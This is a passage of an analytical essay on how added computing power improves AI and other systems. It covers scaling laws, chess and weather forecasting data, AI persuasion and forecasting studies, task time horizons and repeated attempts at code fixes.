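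Speeds like these would matter in games that keep running while the model thinks. If GPT-6.1-sol spent all of its 19 seconds writing tokens, a mode 14 times faster would cut the wait to 1.4 seconds, which is still two moves too late in Snake. A mode 150 times faster would cut it to 0.13 seconds, less than Jev takes. GPT-6.1-sol could then come close to its score of 43.9 with the game paused, and any further speed would add almost nothing.

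### The case for larger and slower models

A company with faster hardware can run a larger model at the same speed as before instead of selling faster answers. Some people expect companies to prefer this for the hardest work, such as running a business. Many users preferred GPT-4 to the quicker GPT-3.5 because its answers were better. On this view, companies will keep using faster hardware to get better decisions, and AI systems for the most complex tasks may end up within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed. That range is a guess, and nobody yet knows how much better the larger models would be.

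The prices of today's models give this view some support. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was 9.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model. Opus took 2.3 seconds and cost $10.38 per 1,000 requests, while Luna took 1.3 seconds and cost 14 cents. Opus therefore costs about 1 cent more per decision and avoids about one mistake in every ten decisions, so it is the better choice when a mistake costs more than 10 cents. If the programmer has to wait for the extra second, that threshold rises to about 27 cents. A mistake on almost any decision that a company would call difficult costs more than that, so the slower model is the better buy for those decisions.

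This calculation assumes that the decision is still open when the answer arrives. A company choosing a site for a new factory can usually wait a day for a better analysis. But if a competitor is bidding for the same site, that analysis is useless once the owner has signed with the competitor. As more companies use AI for such decisions, competitors will probably bid sooner.

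## How results in chess, weather forecasting and other fields rose with computing power

A weather service has to publish its forecast on time, but few people benefit if it comes out an hour early. NOAA, the US weather agency, had nearly a trillion times as much computing power in 2017 as in 1956, yet practitioners told Thompson and colleagues that the time allowed for each calculation had stayed much the same. The agency used its faster computers for more detailed calculations. The average error of the three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. The forecasts would not have improved if extra compute only increased speed, as premise 4 claims.

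### Ten times the compute for each equal step

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five fields, including chess. They collected Go games played between programs and people since 1990. They measured progress in protein folding by scores from CASP, a competition to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, and in oil exploration by the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells. In each field, they fitted a straight line to the results against the logarithm of compute.

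| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Temperature, seven days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F less error | 73% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

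Some of these lines rest on very little data. The researchers could work out how much compute the method used in only five of about 200 papers on protein folding. They had also planned to study four oil companies, but two had too few data points, and they didn't trust Chevron's figures, which often jumped between 0% and 100% success from one year to the next.

In all five fields, each tenfold increase in compute improved results by the same amount, so steady progress required exponential growth in compute. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year between 1972 and 2017, or roughly eight tenfold increases, and its forecasts improved by 2.8 degrees. The scaling laws for language models describe a similar pattern.

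Looking further ahead in chess or adding detail to a weather model multiplies the calculation required. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a chess program has to examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometre wide, with more layers and more variables, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power. If the fitted line relating error to computing power held that far, the error in three-day temperature forecasts would fall by another 1.1 degrees. NOAA would need 18 years to reach that much computing power at its past rate of growth.

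Thompson and colleagues also fitted a formula that economists normally use for capital. By that measure, doubling compute improves results by 1.4% to 8%, depending on the field, while doubling physical capital raises a country's output by 19% to 32%. The comparison is loose because a 1% gain in chess rating isn't equivalent to a 1% gain in national income. Compute still had a large effect because its use grew by 38% to 145% a year.

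People don't always want to pay for further improvement, however. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and then fell. Programs kept getting stronger on cheaper hardware, but after Deep Blue won, there was less reason to spend a lot of money on a slightly better program.

### Compute or better methods?

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for about half or more of the improvement in these fields. Their percentages measure how closely the results follow the fitted line, so they can include gains from anything else that improved at the same time, especially algorithms. The researchers acknowledge that the percentages include gains from the new algorithms needed to use the extra power.

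Two quantities that both grow for decades will look related even if neither affects the other. To guard against this, the researchers also compared the changes from one data point to the next. On this test, ten times the compute added 209 points in Go but only 93 in chess, where the evidence was weak. It reduced the three-day temperature error by 0.21 degrees and raised BP's success rate by 22 percentage points. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, the researchers found no clear effect. The test may be too strict, because programmers need time to learn how to use a new machine.

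The original oil estimate is particularly hard to interpret. In the model, BP's success rate at a given level of compute falls by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites run out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would have added 228 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%. The two estimates make sense only together, and when both trends run steadily for years, the data can't reliably separate their effects.

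Experiments are better evidence that computing power causes improvement. NOAA can let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would produce a better forecast. These tests help the agency get money for new computers.

A similar experiment in protein folding suggests that the method matters more than the fitted line implies. The Rosetta@home group at the University of Washington gave its existing method more compute and changed nothing else. For the hardest proteins, Thompson and colleagues report the gain from ten times the compute as 0.3 points in a table and as 3% in the text. Both figures are less than half of the 6.7 points in the table above. Most of that larger gain must have come from newer methods that could use more compute.

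Chess programmers have tested software and hardware separately and found that improving either one strengthens play without the other. A modern program on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, which Deep Blue reached by examining 200 million positions a second. Old programs also play much better on modern computers.

By the late 1970s, geophysicists exploring for oil knew how to map rock in three dimensions from the echoes of shock waves, but their computers couldn't solve the equations until the early 1980s. About 70% of wells succeed with three-dimensional maps, compared with 30% to 35% without them. This gain required both the mapping method and faster computers, so no calculation can divide the credit between them.

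### AlphaFold and learned weather models

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, one of the five systems in the protein data, reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 at CASP in 2020. Earlier programs searched through possible shapes for each protein. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 shapes that biologists had determined in the laboratory, and could then predict a typical new one in minutes.

AlphaFold's final training run took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so the run used about 0.6 seconds of one core's time per protein, not counting experiments and failed versions. Training therefore accounts for very little of the compute per prediction. AlphaFold gave much better results for a given amount of compute, but it could do so only because biologists had spent decades collecting the data.

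In weather forecasting, developers moved most of the computing from making forecasts to training the model. DeepMind's GraphCast (Lam et al., *Science*, 2023) trained for about four weeks on 32 chips and could then produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip. A conventional model can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. Training GraphCast took as much chip time as about 1.3 million forecasts. A service that ran it four times a day would take nearly 900 years to use that much chip time, or about 18 years if it made 50 slightly different forecasts each time to see how far they diverged.

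The relationship between computing power and accuracy also changed in weather forecasting. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 measures. But it was trained on 39 years of weather data reconstructed partly with a physical model, and each of its forecasts starts from a physical model's estimate of the current weather. Its speed therefore depends partly on calculations that physical models have already done.

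### Draws and chaos

Perfect play is the limit in chess. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, though nobody has proved it. Ratings depend only on results, so two nearly perfect programs will have nearly the same rating even if one uses a thousand times as much compute. In 2018 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaZero had won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drawn 839. AlphaZero therefore scored 57.5% of the available points, equivalent to a lead of about 52 Elo points. If two stronger programs drew 98 of 100 games and the better one won the other two, its lead would be only about 7 points.

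Handicap games can show improvement in chess programs that draws hide. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, people could still beat the best chess computers of the late 1990s if the computer started one pawn down. Today's programs can give a top player a handicap of about 2.4 pawns. The gains have slowed somewhat, but it isn't clear that they have stopped.

Weather forecasts also have a limit that a faster computer can't remove. On the fitted line, nine more tenfold increases in compute would reduce the three-day error to zero, so improvement has to slow before then. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If errors double every day and a half, measurements that are ten times as accurate add only five days, because the smaller error grows to the size of the original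 after 3.3 doublings. Lorenz also argued that the smallest errors grow fastest. If so, each further tenfold improvement in accuracy adds less time than the last, and the total time gained stays finite.

The usual estimate is that weather can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that forecasts of day-to-day weather outside the tropics could be useful for about ten days with current measurements, and for up to five days more with measurements ten times as accurate. In 2025 Vonich and Hakim got useful forecasts beyond 30 days from GraphCast, a learned weather model, by adjusting the starting conditions. But they had to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, and learned models may underestimate how fast tiny errors grow. The limit may be longer than two weeks, but nobody has yet shown how a forecaster could reach it in practice.

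### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that few real-world tasks give AI as much room to outperform people as chess does. In a passage quoted by the economics writer Noah Smith in Asia Times, they explain that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the world is partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, describes both predictions as already falsified or soon to be.

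In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people discussed a British policy question by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the questions and been paid to research them.

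The debaters then studied the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written in their place, but still trailed it by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, its lead vanished. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say, although the researchers changed length and speed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

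The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and the unrestricted one about 37. The unrestricted AI's result was 4.2 points higher, which is about 2.6 points for each doubling of the number of claims. Accurate claims weren't noticeably more persuasive than inaccurate ones.

This kind of gain can't continue for long, because people have to read the messages. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, over an average of 6.5 turns. An average reader needs eight minutes to read that much, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If the messages tripled in length again, reading them would take 24 minutes. The AI was already fast enough for its task, so writing faster would not have helped, though better arguments might have.

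The result counts against the idea that people are near the limit in persuasion, at least in text, where their typing speed holds them back. It doesn't really test the prediction about self-interest. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Donating cost people something, but very little, and many people already support the cause. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect.

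In forecasting, AI has caught up with people but hasn't clearly passed them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, had an error score of 0.081 on the benchmark ForecastBench, against 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. By July, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth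 place.

These comparisons have weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate how they would do now. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the supposedly hard questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, can be answered from a database alone. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI company compares the tournaments to exhibition matches. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse, and that its main advantage is doing a week of his research in half an hour.

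Parity between AI and people is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would also occur if AI were on its way to surpassing people. A 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and others offers evidence for a nearby limit on forecasting accuracy. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Scott Alexander replies in the Astral Codex Ten essay that sports leagues deliberately keep their games hard to predict. On Metaculus, where many questions concern geopolitics, professionals have improved on a guess of 50% by about three times as much as the sports markets did.

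Alexander thinks it more likely than not that AI will go far beyond the best people, and he made three estimates of how far, using arithmetic he admits is crude. If skilled forecasters give an event a 50% chance and it then happens, he estimates that the best possible AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%. Even the highest figure leaves most of the uncertainty in place. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new predictions from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which should at least make the comparison with today's AI fairer.

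## When training larger models brings smaller gains

Chess programs gained about the same number of rating points from every tenfold increase in compute. Language models gain less from each tenfold increase than from the one before, at least as measured by loss, which developers watch during training. A higher loss means the model predicts text worse. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If that probability is one in nine, the loss is ln 9, or about 2.2. A model with an average loss of 2.2 is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

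### How loss falls with compute

In its simplest form, the scaling law that researchers fit to their training runs relates the loss L to training compute C:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

The floor E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can be certain how another person's sentence will continue. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible error. A sets its size, and the exponent α determines how quickly it shrinks as compute C grows.

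If α is 0.15, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 29%, since 10^(−0.15) is about 0.71. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.15), or about a hundred times the compute. The table shows this for a model with a loss of 2.2 and a floor of 1.7.

| Training compute | Reducible error | Loss | Improvement from the latest tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.20 | – |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 0.15 |
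| 100 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.88 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.13 | 1.83 | 0.05 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute removes the same share of the remaining reducible error, so each increase removes less than the one before. Ten thousand times the compute reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among nine equally likely tokens to choosing among about six, and unlimited compute would reduce it only to five and a half.

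Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is training compute. Their formula sets no minimum loss above zero, so the exponent applies to the whole loss, and halving it would take about a million times the compute. They saw no sign of the curve levelling off, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

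Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor and separated the effects of model size and data. From more than 400 training runs at DeepMind they estimated

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. At the best balance, both error terms shrink together as the budget grows. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, derives the exponent for compute in that case. It is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, which here gives 0.34 × 0.28/0.62, or 0.15.

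The true exponent could be somewhat higher. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which the team later confirmed. Their corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and implies an exponent of 0.18 for compute. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes 34% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute instead of 100. The fit in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used a different collection of web text, also implies an exponent of about 0.18.

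*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that nobody has a settled explanation of why loss follows this kind of curve. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight bend in their data, so predictions based only on small models would have differed from those based on large ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the law as a description of the range researchers have measured. Extending it by another factor of a thousand is an informed guess.

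### Gains smaller than the law predicts

If one tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.15 and the next lowers it by 0.10, the developer hasn't necessarily run into a new obstacle, because the scaling law predicts shrinking gains like these. Something else has gone wrong only if a tenfold increase removes clearly less than the 29% of reducible error that the law predicts.

Training larger models could bring smaller gains if developers run short of text. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if a developer increases only the model's size or only its data. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, its reducible error is 0.157. The limited model size accounts for 0.081 of this and the limited data for 0.075, which a larger model would not reduce. The table compares a developer who increases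 both model size and data with one who has no more text and can only make the model larger.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Reducible error, larger model and more text | Reducible error, larger model only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.083 |

With more text, each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 34% of the reducible error. Without more text, successive tenfold increases remove 29%, 18% and 10%, and the reducible error can never fall below 0.075. The gains shrink because there is no new text to train on, but a developer who saw those results might conclude that larger models had stopped working. Finding more text would help, as would training that doesn't depend on existing text.

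### Will cheaper models catch up?

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that because of these shrinking gains, models trained on small budgets will end up almost as good as the best. They imagine a developer who always spends $1,000 on training and a leading company that starts with the same amount but multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year. Each year, better hardware gives both of them 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The table shows the difference in loss, calculated from their formula, which has an exponent of 0.155.

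| Years | Company's spending relative to the small developer's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 |
| 3 | 46 times | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 |
| 15 | 200 million times | 0.03 |

The company's lead peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the company outspends the small developer by a growing amount. Both models approach the same floor, and the company's gets close to it first. If this is right, extra compute will eventually add little even when a company uses it to train better models. The conclusion of the argument about fast systems would then hold without premise 4, that more compute only makes a system faster.

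In the model, the small developer gets every improvement in algorithms immediately and for free, but in practice companies keep some of their methods secret. Slower sharing or a smaller exponent would delay the convergence. Gundlach and colleagues put the peak at about ten years when the exponent is close to Kaplan's.

Their data support only part of the argument. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the best commercial models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best at any price. That comparison is about the cost of using a model, which has fallen very quickly. For models with equal training budgets, the researchers had no estimates of compute, so they used parameter counts instead. The gap there seemed constant or growing, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

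A small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in ability. For example, very few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that can't add has only slightly higher loss than one that can. The floor on loss applies to predicting a fixed body of human writing, but a model that also learns by trial and error may acquire skills that the writing doesn't contain.

### Scores with a maximum and measures without one

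In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, all three researchers and two colleagues (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that whether the gap between the two developers closes depends on how ability is measured. They prove that if a measure has a maximum and never falls as compute grows, the gap must close in the long run, because both developers approach the same best value. If the measure has no maximum and grows steadily, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and very few useful measures grow that slowly. When a measure rises with the logarithm of compute, as chess ratings did, the gap widens every year.

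In chess, a gain of 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by about four, if we ignore draws. A program that starts level with its opponent would win 50% of its games, then 80%, 94% and 98.5% after successive tenfold increases. The rating rises by the same amount each time, but the win rate soon has almost no room to improve. A phone is enough to beat a grandmaster, though more compute can still help against the best chess programs.

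Something similar may happen with longer tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Fogelson and colleagues used METR's older finding that time horizons double about every seven months. In their illustration, the cheaper model follows the same path at 55% of the pace. The table shows both developers' time horizons and success rates on one-hour tasks, calculated with the paper's formulas.

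| Years from a common start | Time horizon, leading model | Time horizon, cheaper model | One-hour tasks, leading model | One-hour tasks, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 64 minutes | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

After ten years the cheaper model is less than three points behind on one-hour tasks, but its time horizon is about 200 times shorter. These figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't a forecast. A programmer who checks the assistant's work every hour has less and less reason to pay for the leading model, but one who wants to hand over an entire project and return when it is finished would benefit from it for much longer.

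Small gains can still matter in contests. If a contract goes to whichever company has the best model, the leader can win every time with a tiny advantage, even on a measure that has nearly reached its maximum.

### How much of the flattening comes from the test

Shukla's December 2025 essay, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, estimates that increasing training compute tenfold now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. It estimates that the gain per tenfold increase is about 12 points at 10^25 arithmetic operations, 3 points at 10^26, and less than 1 point beyond 10^27.

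These numbers come from an S-shaped curve that reaches 90% at about 10^25 operations and levels off near 95%. On this curve, more compute beyond 10^25 operations can add at most about five percentage points. Any S-shaped curve flattens eventually, and Shukla anchored this one to just two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, which are too few to show where it levels off. The essay also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that value for model size. Their exponent for compute is less than half as large.

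Even without a limit at 95%, gains would shrink as scores approached 100%. When a question requires a long chain of correct tokens and the model usually succeeds, the model's error rate is roughly proportional to the reducible error. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the wrong answers would then take about 90 times the compute, which means that ten times the compute would remove about 30% of them. The table applies this 30% reduction to different starting scores, although the approximation is less accurate for lower scores.

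| Score before | Wrong answers per 1,000, before | Wrong answers per 1,000, after | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 350 | 15 |
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 6 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 3 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 1.5 |

The model's errors fall by the same proportion in every row, yet the gain shrinks from 15 points to 1.5. We would therefore expect a model that already scores about 95% to gain only 1 to 2 points, even if its error rate kept falling by the same proportion. We can't tell from MMLU-Pro scores whether that progress has also slowed. To find out, researchers need tests on which the best models still make many mistakes.

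None of this makes the gain more valuable to someone who needs only a score of 90%. But if each wrong answer costs a company $1,000, going from 50 to 35 errors per 1,000 questions saves $15,000, which is easy to overlook when the gain is reported as 1.5 points.

### What small improvements do for long jobs

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning as the earlier example of a 100-step job to argue that short tests underestimate the benefits of larger models. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a model completes a job of H steps half the time when p^H = 0.5, so

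H = ln 0.5/ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, although its score on a test of single steps would rise by less than one point.

However, raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means cutting errors to a tenth. If errors per step fall as slowly as the reducible error does, with an exponent of 0.15, that would take about 4.6 million times the compute.

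| Training compute | Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps gained from the latest tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 69 | – |
| 10 | 0.71% | 98 | 29 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 138 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0.35% | 195 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 0.25% | 276 | 81 |

Each tenfold increase in compute now adds more steps than the one before, although it lowers the error rate by less. The gain per unit of compute still shrinks, from about three steps at the start to less than a hundredth of a step at the end.

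The formula depends on independence, which Sinha and colleagues tested with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

The researchers tested seven models from two families, and all except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Larger models took more turns to reach that point, and the benefit of size didn't appear to shrink, but neither family had more than four sizes, which is too few to fit a scaling law.

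Accuracy fell during the task partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was entirely correct, but wrong totals still made them less accurate. Wrong totals didn't have this effect on models trained to reason before answering, possibly because those models worked out each turn without relying on their earlier answers.

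The formula can also be too pessimistic, because an assistant can often repair its mistakes, whereas in this experiment any mistake counted as a failure. The researchers describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, which also involves choosing what to do and coping with surprises. I find the argument convincing as a warning about short tests, but forecasting what more training compute would achieve requires an estimate of how quickly errors per step fall, which the experiment doesn't provide.

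### What the recent record shows

Epoch AI, the research institute behind the corrected scaling law, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. The index estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability, so harder tests can extend the scale after models have mastered the easy ones. Its page *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8 points, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page (September 2026) lists the newer model at 167. Progress since September 2024 has averaged about 14 points a year, with no sign of the levelling off that Shukla's curve would suggest.

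Fogelson and colleagues report that the index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, which they take to have grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would be about 23 points for every tenfold increase in compute. But they also assume that better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year. If we count those improvements as extra compute, the total grows about elevenfold a year, and the same data give only 13 points per tenfold increase. Compute itself would then account for about 8 of the 14 points and algorithms for the other 6.

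METR's time horizons have grown even faster. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) lists horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimates that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, which is about 17-fold growth a year. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or about 8-fold growth a year.

Small improvements in loss, even when they compound, can't explain growth that fast. If effective compute grows elevenfold a year and the exponent is 0.15, the jobs models can complete would become only about 1.4 times longer each year. Either errors on METR's tasks fall much faster than errors in predicting text, or models have become better at repairing their mistakes, using tools and reasoning before they act, all of which developers have worked on.

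METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. A correction in March had reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Horizons also depend on the chosen success rate. A model's horizon at 80% success is only about a fifth as long as at 50%, so GPT-5's would fall from 214 minutes to roughly 43. If tasks consisted of identical, independent steps, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ considerably in difficulty.

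### Training by trial and error

Some of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good results. This method doesn't need new human text, so it could avoid the data shortage that would limit Chinchilla's successors. It also needs its own scaling law, because the error in predicting human text is no longer the right measure of success.

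In board games, the gains look like those of chess programs. Fogelson and colleagues cite studies of Hex, Pentago and Connect Four in which each doubling of training compute raised ratings by about the same amount. For language models, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare reinforcement learning methods in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). As compute increased, performance followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off at different heights for different methods. Other choices mainly affected how much compute a model needed to approach its limit. Using smaller runs, they successfully predicted the results of one that took 100,000 hours.

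The training method can therefore cause a plateau in reinforcement learning, and a developer who reaches one may gain more by changing the method than by adding compute. The curves also show success rates, which can't exceed 100%, so the tests may again cause part of the levelling off. Lu notes that researchers haven't agreed on a formula for this kind of training. Without one, we can't say how much the next tenfold increase in compute should improve results, or whether a disappointing result is worse than expected.

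### Separating compute from better methods

Developers have found better ways to train models with the same compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice encouraged large models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should instead each grow by about 3.2 times. They tested this by comparing Chinchilla with DeepMind's earlier Gopher model, which was four times as large but had learned from only 300 billion tokens. The two models took about the same compute to train, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, an earlier version of the knowledge test.

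Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's reducible error was 14% lower than Gopher's, an improvement that would otherwise have taken roughly twice the compute. A chart of scores by release date would show Chinchilla above Gopher, but not that the improvement came from something other than compute.

The contributions of compute and better algorithms can't always be added together, because an algorithm's value can depend on how much compute the developer already has. Fogelson and colleagues cite evidence that many better algorithms help large models more than small ones. For example, an algorithm might double the effective compute of a small model but multiply that of a large one by ten.

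To measure the effect of compute alone, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same method and kind of text, then give them all the same long tasks. The experiment with running totals came close, but within any one model family, the largest model it tested was at most eight times the size of the smallest.

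## When more computation per task stops helping

Training a larger model takes months, but anyone with access to a finished model can use more compute immediately by letting it work longer. On many tasks that researchers have measured, the extra time improves the result. On others it adds almost nothing, and on a few it makes the answer worse. The improvements contradict premise 4, that extra compute only adds speed. If that premise were right, a coding assistant that needs one minute for a fix could not produce a better one by using the ten minutes the programmer can wait.

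### Longer reasoning and more attempts

The assistant can use the nine minutes for one longer chain of reasoning. It can also submit a fix, reconsider and submit another, or run several copies that each start from scratch. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review, warns that these methods all go by one name but fail in different ways.

Unlike a single chain of reasoning, several attempts at a task produce several answers, and somebody has to choose between them. Suppose each attempt to fix a bug works with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A programmer who can recognise a working fix will therefore get one about 99% of the time, while a programmer who picks at random will get one only 20% of the time.

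A test suite can do this, but most tests let some wrong fixes through. Suppose the tests pass 95% of correct fixes and 10% of wrong ones, and the assistant keeps trying until a fix passes. The probability that the passing fix is correct is

0.2 × 0.95/(0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 70%.

More attempts cannot raise this figure. The table shows how it depends on the difficulty of the bug and the strictness of the tests.

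| Chance that one attempt is correct | Passing fix is correct, if tests pass 10% of wrong fixes | Passing fix is correct, if tests pass 1% of wrong fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 96% |
| 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% |

Harder problems need stricter tests. When correct answers are rare, most of the answers that pass a check will be wrong, even if the same check works well for easy bugs.

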